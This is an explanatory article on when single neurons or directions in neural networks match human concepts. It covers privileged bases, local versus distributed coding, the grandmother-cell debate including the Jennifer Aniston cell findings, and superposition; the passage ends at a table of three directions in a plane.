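# Neural analogs of concepts: when a neuron or feature matches a concept, and what that match can explain

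## Neurons, concepts and what a neural analog would be

A neural analog of a concept is a single part of a neural network that stands for that concept. For example, one neuron, or a direction in the combined activity of many neurons, might stand for "the text is in French" or "there is a wheel in the picture". This is a working term, since the literature has no agreed name. The idea comes from neuroscience and is one of the main ideas in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a trained network's internal workings produce its outputs. Training sets a network's numbers automatically, without anyone assigning them meanings. If some parts still match human concepts, people can start to describe the network using those concepts. Researchers disagree about how often such matches occur, what would establish them, and how much they explain.

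### The parts of a network

An artificial neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer consists of simple units, the neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$. What comes out is the neuron's activation for that input:

$$a_i = \sigma(w_{i1}x_1 + w_{i2}x_2 + \dots + w_{im}x_m + b_i)$$

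One common choice of $\sigma$, called ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps that reduce the network's errors. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, and only the activations change from one input to the next. The list of activations of all $n$ neurons in a layer is the layer's activation vector, a point in $n$-dimensional space.

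A direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons, for example $d = \alpha a_i + \beta a_j + \dots$. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are not part of the network, so a researcher has to find them by some outside method. A single neuron is the special case where one neuron has a coefficient of 1 and the rest have 0. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, gives the example of a word embedding (the vector a model assigns to a word), which might have one direction for singular versus plural and another for small versus large.

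Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries one vector for each token from layer to layer. This running vector is the residual stream. In a standard layer, two components read from it and add their results back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

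Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. The MLP has the form $W_2\,\sigma(W_1h + b_1) + b_2$, where $W_1$ maps the stream into a hidden layer, which is usually much wider, $\sigma$ acts on each hidden unit individually, and $W_2$ maps the result back. In a transformer, "neuron" normally means one of these hidden units, although Mueller and colleagues use the word for any coordinate of any layer's vector.

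The reason for the narrower usage is that the choice of axes affects what a hidden layer computes. If two hidden units have sums of 3 and −1, ReLU turns the pair into (3, 0). If the pair is first rotated 45 degrees counterclockwise, both coordinates are positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back returns (3, −1). The hidden layer is therefore said to have a privileged basis. The residual stream has no operation like ReLU that acts on each coordinate separately. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) concludes that calling the coordinates neurons is meaningless without a privileged basis. In a layer that has one, concepts can line up with neurons but don't have to.

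### Concepts and features

Here, a concept is a property of the input or the task that a person can state. Philosophers have never agreed on what concepts are, so *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) instead describes what they do. Concepts let people sort things. For example, the concept "metro" applies to the systems in Munich and London but not to most other objects. Concepts also make certain tasks possible, as when a child who has learned addition solves sums she has never seen before. She may have learned the concept only in part, so that she can add positive numbers but not negative ones.

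Barez and colleagues define a concept more loosely, as a reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts, whether or not any person has a word for it. The looser definition is useful because a search that starts from a list of human concepts can't find any others. Freiesleben speculates that most of the concepts useful for pure prediction are probably ones humans lack.

"Feature" is the more troublesome word because it can refer to either side of the match. It can mean a property of the input, such as the pleats of a sweater in one of Freiesleben's examples, or a part of the network. Within the network, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) identifies four different objects called features: a neuron, a direction, a node in a circuit, and an element of the dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder (a second network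 trained to redescribe the activity of the first). *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, combines the two senses by applying the word to interpretable properties "encoded in neurons".

Olah concedes that a satisfying definition of "feature" is surprisingly hard to find. He dislikes the proposal that a feature is any function of the input, because "car or cat" would then be as good a feature as "car". He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a network's representation can be decomposed, though he admits that this is fuzzier. He also suggests that features are the things a network would ideally devote a neuron to if it had enough neurons, which oddly defines features by reference to a network nobody has built. It is easier to call the property a "concept" and the part of the network a "neuron", "direction" or "dictionary feature".

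### What counts as an analog

Freiesleben offers the most usable definition. A part U of a model represents a learned concept C if it meets two conditions. First, U coactivates with C, meaning that it becomes active when the input contains instances of C. Second, U has the concept's functional role, meaning that removing or manipulating U eliminates or changes whatever C contributed to the prediction. For example, a unit would represent addition if it were active each time the network added, and if removing it made the network fail at ordinary sums it could previously do. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) applies the definition to features in language models. Restricting U to a single neuron or direction gives a definition of a neural analog.

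Barez and colleagues describe an ideal case, a neuron for "blue". Its activation is large whenever the token is the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing it by hand shifts the model's output towards or away from things related to blue. Requiring near-zero activation on other tokens goes beyond Freiesleben's coactivation condition. Read literally, that condition concerns only inputs that contain the concept, so a neuron that was active on every input would meet it.

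Researchers use several terms for a neuron that corresponds to one concept. Bereska and Gavves call such a neuron monosemantic, and one that corresponds to several unrelated concepts polysemantic. Other writers say "concept neuron", and psychologists say "localist unit". Neuroscientists use "grandmother cell" for a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. *ConceptTracer* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing single neurons, links the interest in directly interpretable neurons to that hypothesis. These terms overlap but are not equivalent. For instance, "monosemantic" describes what one neuron responds to, and leaves open whether its neighbours respond to the same thing.

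### From one neuron to the whole layer

The table lists kinds of match between a concept and a network, from tightest to loosest, for a layer of 1,000 neurons.

| What matches the concept | What one must specify to state the match | Candidates to search |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron, which responds to nothing else | The neuron: "neuron 12 is French" | 1,000 |
| One neuron, which responds to other concepts too | The neuron, and a list of its other concepts | 1,000 |
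| A small set of neurons, say three | Which three, and how to combine them | About 166 million triples |
| One direction | Up to 1,000 coefficients | Infinitely many |
| A subspace or a curve | Several directions, or a shape within them | Infinitely many |
| An arbitrary function of the whole layer | In effect, a further program | Infinitely many, of any complexity |

A correspondence is simpler the more restricted this map is, however complicated the concept. A single neuron for "sarcasm", for example, would be a simple correspondence to a complicated concept. The ordering is somewhat rough, since the first two rows need the same map from concept to neuron. In the second row, though, an observer can no longer infer from activity in neuron 12 that the text is in French.

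The restriction matters because, with a flexible enough map, one can find almost anything. Researchers often test for a concept with a probe, a small classifier trained to read the concept off a layer's activations. Joshi and colleagues describe a 2019 control experiment by Hewitt and Liang in which probes also learned to predict randomly assigned labels. That success reflects the probe's capacity to memorise. The problem is most severe at the bottom of the table. Some function of a photograph's raw pixels computes whether it shows a cat, yet nobody would say that the pixels contain an analog of "cat".

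Moving down the table has other drawbacks besides this one. Mueller and colleagues note that one can intervene on every neuron in turn without adding anything to the network. Sets of neurons are already hard to search exhaustively, since a layer of $n$ neurons has $2^n$ of them. Directions require fitting extra parameters, which introduces errors of its own. Whole layers are easy to search because a network has few of them, but knowing that a layer holds some information doesn't show how the layer encodes or uses that information.

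Researchers have still moved down the table, because concepts often don't match the entries higher up. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) outlines this history. Early work found individual units aligned with visual concepts, but doubts about single units led researchers to look for patterns across many units, and then to learned dictionary features. These features can be easier to interpret than neurons, but they are not the only way to divide up a layer's activity. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, seem to need more than one direction; Mueller and colleagues cite the days as lying on a circle.

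### Four claims about one neuron

Someone who says "neuron 12 is the French neuron" may mean that the neuron responds only to French, that it responds to every French text, that no other neuron does its job, or that the network uses it when handling French. People often confuse these claims, but some can be true of a neuron while others are false. An invented layer of three neurons, given French texts, German texts and computer code, illustrates this. The middle columns give the share of texts on which each neuron is active.

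| | French | German | Code | Effect of setting the neuron to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 40% | 0% | 0% | Predictions on French get worse |
| Neuron 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | Predictions on German get worse; French is unaffected |
| Neuron 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | None |

Neuron 1 responds only to French, and the network uses it for French, but it misses more than half of the French texts. Neuron 2 responds to every French text, but it is a poor candidate for "the French neuron" because it is just as active on German and the network does not depend on it for French. It is a better match for German, since it is the only neuron that responds to every German text and the network needs it for German, but it is not exclusive to German. Neuron 3's activity matches code perfectly by any measure, yet the neuron has almost no effect on the network's output. This can happen if its outgoing weights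 are close to zero.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) build part of this separation into a test for verbal descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. The test has two modes, and a neuron can do well in one and badly in the other. In the first, they check whether the neuron activates on "all and only" the texts that refer to the concept in the description, which covers both exclusivity and completeness. In the second, they intervene on the neuron to check whether it is a causal mediator of the concept, that is, whether the concept influences the output through this neuron.

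Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction for whole layers. If a layer's activations predict that a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes the refusal, because something earlier in the network could cause both the activations and the refusal.

The easiest question to forget is whether any other neuron responds to the concept, because looking at one neuron cannot answer it. Freiesleben cites the image classifier ResNet, where a method that matches units to labelled image regions linked up to 37 units to the concept "airplane". Someone who examined only one of those units might have mistaken it for the only airplane unit.

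### Reading an algorithm from the weights

Neurons with single meanings would be very useful because they would make the weights interpretable. A weight by itself is only a number, but if we know what the neurons at both ends stand for, we can read it as the influence of one concept on another.

Suppose a vision network has a "wheel" neuron and a "window" neuron, each with activation 0 or 1, and a neuron in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{wheel} + \text{window} - 1.5)$. This neuron outputs 0.5 when both are active and 0 otherwise, so it can be read as a rule that a wheel and a window together count towards "car". If the "wheel" neuron also responds to cats' faces, a cat at a window activates the "car" neuron too, and the rule is false even though the weights are the same.

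Olah compares the task to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. The parameters correspond to the program's instructions and the activations to its variables, and a reader can't understand a line such as `y = x + 5` without knowing what x and y are. One reason to read the weights is that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the size of the input, so nobody can understand a large network by going through its inputs one by one. The weights, though, are a finite description of what the network does on all of them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) express the hope that by studying the connections between neurons "we can find meaningful algorithms in the weights". According to Bereska and Gavves, if every neuron were monosemantic, understanding a network completely would be as tractable as characterising its neurons and their connections.

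People have done this for very small networks. Mueller and colleagues say the first study of this kind was arguably the 1986 paper by Rumelhart and others that popularised backpropagation, still the standard way to train networks, because Rumelhart and his colleagues inspected each activation and weight and labelled the rules they found. Reading the weights is less direct in a transformer, because a neuron in one MLP has no single weight connecting it to a neuron in a later one. The earlier neuron adds a multiple of its column of $W_2$ to the residual stream, and the later neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream using its own row of $W_1$. The effective weight between them is the dot product of that column and that row, though this ignores normalisation and any changes the layers in between make to the signal.

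Olah claims less than the slogan suggests. He grants that many neurons are polysemantic and says that a network of such neurons is much harder, though not impossible, to reverse engineer. He thinks it is essential that activations break down into parts one can understand independently, and those parts could be directions. He also expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program, and he doesn't expect it to produce a short explanation.

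Freiesleben warns that people want networks to be "logical concept machines" and go looking for confirmation. He says he would change his mind if a network's individual units coactivated with human concepts and removing those units also removed the concepts' role in the network's predictions.

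## Local and distributed representation, and the grandmother cell dispute

Psychologists and neuroscientists argued about whether single units represent single concepts long before anyone studied language models. Most framed the question in terms of "local" and "distributed" representation, and *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the standard definitions. In a local representation, each entity has its own computing element. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element helps represent many entities.

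In a distributed code, each concept activates many cells and each cell responds to many concepts. Both conditions matter. Suppose someone's brain had a separate group of twenty cells for each of ten people. Seeing one of them would activate many cells, but no cell would respond to more than one person. This code doesn't exactly fit the definition of either local or distributed, though it is closer to a local code with spare copies.

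Plaut and McClelland (2010) point out in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* that a code is also local or distributed only relative to a list of entities. Their example is an early model of reading with a layer of units for letters in each position and, above it, a layer of units for words. The word "time" activates four letter units, each of which also helps to represent other words, so the letter layer is local for letters but distributed for words.

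Sparse codes lie between the local and distributed extremes. Each concept activates several units, but only a small fraction of the total, and each unit helps represent several concepts. The terms "local", "sparse" and "distributed" describe coding within one part of a brain or network. Hinton and colleagues expected different modules for mental images and for sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module, which is compatible with the evidence that different brain areas do different jobs.

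### What a hundred units can label

Suppose a layer has 100 units, each either on or off.

| Code | Concepts it can label | When two concepts are present |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per concept | 100 | Both units are on, and a reader can tell which two |
| Five active units per concept | 75,287,520 | Up to ten units are on, and several pairs may fit them |
| Any pattern of active units | $2^{100}$, about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$ | The combined pattern already labels some other concept |

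The middle figure is the number of ways to choose five units from 100. The figures differ enormously, but they count only how many concepts each code can represent one at a time. With one unit per concept, the layer can also represent any of the $2^{100}$ combinations of its 100 concepts. The local code therefore has as many states as the densest code, but it uses them for combinations of 100 concepts rather than for many more single concepts.

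With five active units per concept, two concepts that share no units activate ten. Those ten units can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so if every possible pattern had a meaning, nobody could tell which pair of concepts was present. But a real system could leave most patterns unused. If it used only 10,000, chosen at random, there would be about a 3% chance that any of the 250 other five-unit patterns within the ten active units had a meaning. With three concepts and fifteen active units, the expected number of false concepts is about 0.4. With five concepts and 25 active units, it is about 7. A sparse code can represent a few concepts at once, but it becomes unreliable as more are added.

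This ambiguity is sometimes called the superposition catastrophe. Bowers and three co-authors proposed in 2014 that networks learn highly selective units in order to overcome it. (In interpretability, "superposition" means something else: storing more concepts than a layer has dimensions.)

A related difficulty arises when a code represents an object's properties separately. Hinton and colleagues imagine one group of units for a dot's horizontal position and another for its vertical position. Dots at $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ turn on the same four units as dots at $(x_1, y_2)$ and $(x_2, y_1)$, so the code doesn't record which coordinates go together, which is called the binding problem. A unit for every combination solves it, but on a 10 by 10 grid that takes 100 units instead of 20. The problem can also affect local codes, since each unit in the example stands for a single coordinate.

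Hinton and colleagues' main argument for distributed codes is efficiency. A unit that is on with probability $p$ conveys $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits on average. That is 1 bit if the unit is on half the time, but about 0.08 bits if it is on 1% of the time, as in a local code for 100 equally common concepts. Units that respond to more things can therefore carry more information.

The chapter applies this to units that each cover a zone of some space, such as the possible positions and orientations of an edge. The pattern of active units changes whenever a point moving through the space crosses the border of a zone. Accuracy, measured by the number of distinct patterns along a line, is proportional to $n r^{k-1}$ for $n$ zones of radius $r$ in $k$ dimensions. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, although each unit becomes less specific. This scheme,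 called coarse coding, works only if few things are present at once, because otherwise several fall in the same zone, and only if neighbouring points should have similar effects.

### What overlap makes possible

Similar concepts should often have similar effects. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A distributed code produces this generalization automatically, because learning the fact changes the outgoing connections of the units active for "chimpanzee", and many of those units are also active for "gorilla". If the person later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further changes to the connections can restrict the fact to the units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes.

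In a local code, changing the connections of the chimpanzee unit does not affect the gorilla unit. Designers of local models usually fix this by letting each unit's activity spread to the units for similar concepts. Hinton and colleagues concede that such a model is hard to tell apart from a distributed one, because in both a concept makes many units active. The main difference they see is that the local model has a particular unit that serves as a "handle" for the concept, which makes it easy to attach a name to the concept.

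Learning a new concept in a local code also requires finding a unit to represent it. Hinton and colleagues consider a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, and a concept that needs a unit connected to six particular units. The chance that any such unit exists is about $10^6 \times (0.01)^6$, or one in a million. In a distributed code, this search is unnecessary because the concept can be learned by slightly changing many existing connections.

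Damage also affects the two kinds of code differently. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to map 20 three-letter words to random "meanings" through a middle layer of 20 units. Each word used many middle units, and each middle unit served many words. After training, the network gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing a middle unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words, whereas in a local code with one unit per word, one word would have been lost entirely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of another word. The experiment is evidence that distributed codes are robust and can link similar inputs to unrelated outputs. It doesn't show that they save units, because the network had as many middle units as words and could have used a local code.

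### Gnostic units, a joke and a neuron doctrine

The serious version of the single-cell idea came from Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines at particular angles, and had proposed that later cells combine the outputs of earlier ones into more complex shapes. In 1967 Konorski extended this hierarchy, arguing that single "gnostic units" at the top stand for whole perceptions, such as a face or a familiar object. He also drew on cases in which brain damage left people unable to recognise particular kinds of things.

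The term "grandmother cell" comes from a story Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon destroys the several thousand cells that respond to a patient's mother, and the patient loses the concept of his mother. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The term came to be used to ridicule the view that the brain has exactly one cell per concept, but Lettvin's story involved thousands of cells, and Konorski also allowed for more than one per perception.

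In his 1972 "neuron doctrine", Horace Barlow proposed that at the higher levels of the brain relatively few cells are active at a time, and that each of them conveys a great deal. He called them cardinal cells, in contrast to William James's older idea of a single "pontifical" cell. Barlow's scheme is a sparse code, because a perception depends on a combination of a few cells. Evidence that a cell is very selective therefore doesn't by itself favour Konorski over Barlow.

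### The Jennifer Aniston cells

The best-known evidence comes from eight people with severe epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes in their brains to find where their seizures started. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports what these electrodes recorded from individual cells in the medial temporal lobe (MTL), which includes the hippocampus and is important for forming long-term memories.

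The researchers first showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview with the patient. They then showed three to eight different views of each person or thing whose picture had produced a response, usually within hours. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time. They counted a response if a neuron's firing exceeded its average level before the picture by five standard deviations and included at least two spikes.

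Across 21 sessions, the researchers recorded 993 units, made up of 343 single cells and 650 signals that each mixed several nearby cells. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those, including 30 single cells, responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing. A unit counted as consistent if grouping the pictures by identity separated its strong responses from its weak ones better than all 99 random groupings did. We can't use these numbers to estimate the share of familiar people for whom a patient has such a cell, because the researchers deliberately chose pictures that had already triggered responses.

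One cell in a patient's hippocampus responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and to none of the other 80 pictures, which included pictures of her with Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. Of the 132 responsive units, eight responded selectively to both a person and that person's name. Since a written name doesn't look like a face, visual similarity can't explain these responses. Another unit responded to pictures of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, in a patient who had mistaken the temple for the Opera House.

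Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that they had found grandmother cells. Eight of the 51 consistent units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. The sessions lasted about half an hour, so the researchers could test only a tiny fraction of the things a cell might respond to. They also thought that if each cell responded to only one thing, they would have been unlikely to find a picture that triggered a response so quickly.

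Later recordings supported their caution. The Aniston cell also responded the next day to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. A cell that responded to Luke Skywalker also responded to Yoda, and another responded to four of the researchers who had worked with the patient. No such result can count against grandmother cells if researchers can always explain it by choosing a broader concept, such as "Jedi", after seeing the responses. A more useful suggestion is that the overlap helps memory, since cells shared by two concepts can link them.

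Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) propose that cells in the medial temporal lobe (MTL) mostly leave out sensory detail, which the neocortex supplies, so a full memory needs both.

### How many cells respond to one concept

A cell that responds to one picture out of 100 might respond to nothing else, or to 1% of everything the patient knows. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, tried to estimate which is more likely. They define sparseness, $a$, as the fraction of stimuli that a cell responds to. If a brain can recognise $U$ things, a strict grandmother cell has $a = 1/U$, while in a fully distributed code $a$ is one half.

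If a cell responds to $s$ of $S$ pictures, and every value of $a$ was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the density

$$f(a) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s}a^s(1-a)^{S-s}$$

If a cell responds to one of 100 pictures, the probability distribution for $a$, the fraction of things it responds to, peaks at 1% and has a mean of about 2%. For someone who recognises 10,000 things, a strict grandmother cell would have $a = 0.01\%$, and an experiment with 100 pictures would have a 1% chance of including the right one. A single cell's record is therefore weak evidence about $a$. Waydo and colleagues combined 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients, including units that never responded.

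Their best estimate was that $a$ lies between 0.2% and 1%, with a mean of 0.54% when they used the same strict threshold as the 2005 experiment. The MTL has roughly a billion neurons, so 0.54% means that about 5 million of them respond to a typical stimulus. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each neuron responds to about 50 to 150 of them, which is very sparse but still far more than one concept per cell.

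At the estimated sparseness of 0.54%, the model predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session, but the average was about 8. Its prediction for the number of pictures that produce a response is closer, at 17.9 against an observed 16.4. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the model gives every cell the same sparseness, whereas real cells may vary a lot. The researchers regard their figures as upper bounds, because electrodes miss silent cells and because the pictures showed familiar things, which may produce more responses.

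They also raise the possibility that the cells signal how recent or familiar something is, rather than what it is. In that case, a cell might respond to one or a few of perhaps several hundred things that the memory system is currently tracking, and millions of cells would still respond to each one.

### The case for localist coding and the replies

In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*, Bowers (2009) challenges the consensus and argues against the parallel distributed processing (PDP) school, the approach to cognition associated with Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart. He notes that some neurons respond very selectively to familiar faces, objects or words, and adds that a cell can respond to several things while "coding for" only one. He also claims that PDP theories are committed to dense codes, whose units are impossible to interpret on their own. He concludes that the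 neuroscience is compatible with localist models and awkward for PDP.

Everyone in the exchange accepts that very selective cells exist, but they disagree about how selective these cells are. Plaut and McClelland discuss a well-known monkey experiment by Young and Yamane, who tested 850 cells in the temporal lobe with 27 faces and found one that responded strongly to one face and weakly to another. That cell might have responded to the whole face, or to some feature that no other face in the set shared. The localist also has to explain what the other 849 cells were doing. If they code for faces outside the set, as a localist would most naturally say, then the selective cell might respond to faces outside the set too.

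Bowers and his critics also read the estimate by Waydo and colleagues differently. Plaut and McClelland say Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli that a cell responds to might all be the same person, and they reply that $a$ counts distinct stimuli. If each cell responded to only one of them, then $a = 1/U$, and a sparseness of at least 0.2% would mean that the patient could recognise at most 500 things. This objection is good if the cells identify what a person sees, but weaker if they keep track of recent or familiar things, since Waydo and colleagues had roughly a few hundred in mind for that case. But then the cells would be poor evidence for Bowers's view, which is about how people identify objects.

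The distinction between responding and coding is harder to assess, because Plaut and McClelland say that Bowers never defined "codes for". They suggest he means where knowledge is located, not which cells are active. In the reading model, the input "blur" also partly activates the unit for "blue", so activity spreads over several units. But the knowledge that "time" is a word is only in the connections of one word unit, so removing that unit removes the word from the model. On this interpretation Bowers's claim makes sense, but recordings of activity can't establish it, because both localized and distributed knowledge can produce activity in many cells.

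The dispute over dense codes is partly about what PDP theory requires. Plaut and McClelland deny that it requires any particular density of activity. They distinguish between how many units are active and to what extent a unit responds to unrelated things, and they say that training determines both. Tasks where similar inputs need similar outputs favour denser activity, which helps generalisation. Tasks like recognising faces or words favour sparser activity, which reduces interference. Bowers had written that evidence of PDP models learning sparse or local codes would falsify a core assumption of the approach. Whether it was a core assumption is a question about the theory's history that recording from more cells can't settle.

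Plaut and McClelland's main objection is that localists can't say which things get their own cell. Someone's grandmother seems clearly to be one thing, but people also recognise a tulip in a vase or a piece of toast that they have never seen before and will never see again. A single unit for toast can't distinguish lightly browned toast from burnt toast, and any finer division will leave out some other difference that matters in some context. If every piece of toast gets its own unit instead, recognising the next piece depends on many units together, and the code is no longer localist.

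Bowers replied in 2010 that single cells need only stand for familiar classes of things. There could be a unit for tulips in general, he argued, while how a particular tulip looks depends on other cells active at other levels of the visual system. McClelland would need a unit for the tulip on his table only if he could tell it apart from other tulips. Bowers thus answers the worry about running out of neurons, but he also concedes that the details of what a person sees depend on a pattern over many cells. The remaining, narrower disagreement is over whether a dedicated cell identifies the familiar thing.

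Bowers complains in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that critics keep missing this restriction. In 2017 Chang and Tsao reported that cells in monkeys' visual cortex respond to dimensions of a "face space", with about 200 cells together specifying a face, and concluded that single cells don't encode individual faces. Bowers objects that the monkeys were looking at human faces they didn't know, for which no localist would expect dedicated cells. Bowers, Martin and Gale also make familiarity the central issue in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*. The objection is fair, and researchers could address it by recording from the same areas while the monkeys look at faces they know well, but it isn't positive evidence for grandmother cells.

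Quian Quiroga and Kreiman also replied to Bowers in 2010, arguing that "distributed", "localist" and "grandmother cell" are points on a continuum, that the boundaries between them are hard to apply to real data, and that it is better to measure sparseness. Part of their disagreement with Bowers was about words, since he counted sparse codes as distributed, while neuroscientists often contrast the two. Measuring sparseness avoids that problem, but it doesn't show what the active cells contribute to recognition.

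The term "localist" is also ambiguous. Michael Page, writing in 2000, calls a model localist if it contains localist representations, even if it also contains distributed ones. The reading model therefore qualifies because of its word layer, whatever its letter layer does. He counts a unit as localist, roughly, if it responds more strongly than the other units to the thing it stands for, so it can still respond more weakly to other things. Asim Roy, in papers from 2012 and 2013, counts a unit as localist if one can interpret its activity without looking at other units. This definition makes localist cells much more common, because a cell that signals a line at a certain angle can qualify. Someone could therefore accept Roy's claim that localist cells are common in the brain and still think that none of them stands for a grandmother.

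The word "category" causes similar trouble. Bowers calls well-known people familiar categories, but a reader of his essay objected that a grandmother is an individual, not a class. By that reader's definition, a cell that responds to a class of things, however narrow, is not a grandmother cell.

### One strong response and ten weak ones

Suppose a researcher records from one cell while showing a subject 100 people's faces. The cell fires ten times for Anna, twice for each of ten other people, and not at all for the remaining 89.

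On Bowers's view, this could be a grandmother cell for Anna. He expects the cell to respond more weakly to similar people, and says it identifies someone only when its firing passes a threshold. If the threshold is five spikes, the cell picks out Anna perfectly. Page would want to know whether any other cell responds more strongly to Anna, and he couldn't learn that from a recording of one cell. For Roy, the cell is localist if ten spikes mean "Anna" whatever the other cells are doing.

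Its sparseness depends on which responses the researcher counts. Counting only responses of five spikes or more gives 1%, and counting every response gives 11%. The human estimates also depend on the threshold, though less strongly. When Waydo and colleagues lowered theirs from five standard deviations to three, their mean estimate rose from 0.54% to 1.2%.

Plaut and McClelland would want the cell tested on more faces. If the ten other people share Anna's narrow jaw, the cell may be responding to narrow jaws, and a stranger with an even narrower one might evoke twelve spikes. The researcher could test this by altering Anna's picture one feature at a time. If the ten look nothing like her, the researcher should check whether they are her friends or colleagues, since the cells for Aniston and Skywalker also responded to people or characters associated with them.

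This doesn't settle whether the two spikes matter. Two spikes from one cell give little information about which of the ten people is present, but a hundred such cells that respond most strongly to different people could together identify that person. The weak responses could equally be a side effect of similarity that has no influence on later cells. To find out, the researcher would have to block only the weak firing and leave the response to Anna intact. If the ten others then became harder to recognise, the cell would be helping to represent eleven people, even though it fires five times as much for Anna.

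## Why one neuron often serves several concepts

Many neurons in artificial networks respond to things with nothing obvious in common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Calling this neuron polysemantic describes what an observer found but doesn't explain why the neuron responds this way, and the same observation could have quite different causes.

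### Where polysemantic neurons come from

The best-known explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. If a layer of 1,000 neurons represents 5,000 concepts, each concept can't have its own neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggest that networks then store concepts as slightly overlapping directions, an arrangement they call superposition. A neuron takes part in many of these directions, so it responds to many concepts.

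But neurons can be polysemantic even when there is plenty of room. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents only two concepts, A and B, with strengths $a$ and $b$. Neuron 1 has activation $n_1 = 2a + b$ and neuron 2 has activation $n_2 = a + 2b$. Both neurons respond to both concepts, yet anyone who knows the two activations can work out the strengths exactly:

$$a = \frac{2n_1 - n_2}{3}, \qquad b = \frac{2n_2 - n_1}{3}$$

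Here the concepts' directions lie at an angle to the neurons' axes, so one neuron can respond to several concepts. Axes drawn along the concepts' directions would each match one concept.

A neuron may also seem to serve several concepts because the observer has missed the one that unites them. Someone who had never thought about refrigeration might see a neuron respond to milk, vaccines and cut flowers, and list three unrelated concepts instead of "things that must stay cold". The opposite mistake is just as easy, because an observer with enough imagination can find one concept that covers almost any list, as with the "Jedi" cell.

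Finally, some neurons may become polysemantic by accident during training. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites 2024 work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose incidentally from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activity.

Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence of superposition on their own. Elhage and colleagues define superposition using a matrix $W$ with one column for each concept's direction and one row for each dimension of the layer. The layer is in superposition if $W^\top W$ has no inverse, which is always true when there are more concepts than dimensions. In the example with two neurons, $W^\top W$ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), so it has an inverse. To show that a real layer is in superposition, a researcher would have to show that it has more concept directions than dimensions, but nobody has a complete list of the concepts.

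### Three concepts in two dimensions

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the idea with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad C = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

When several concepts are present, the layer's activation vector is the sum of their directions. A concept's readout is the dot product of that vector with the concept's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the other two. In the table, each of the two coordinates is a neuron, and the last column shows the readouts after ReLU sets negative values to zero.

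| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readouts for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

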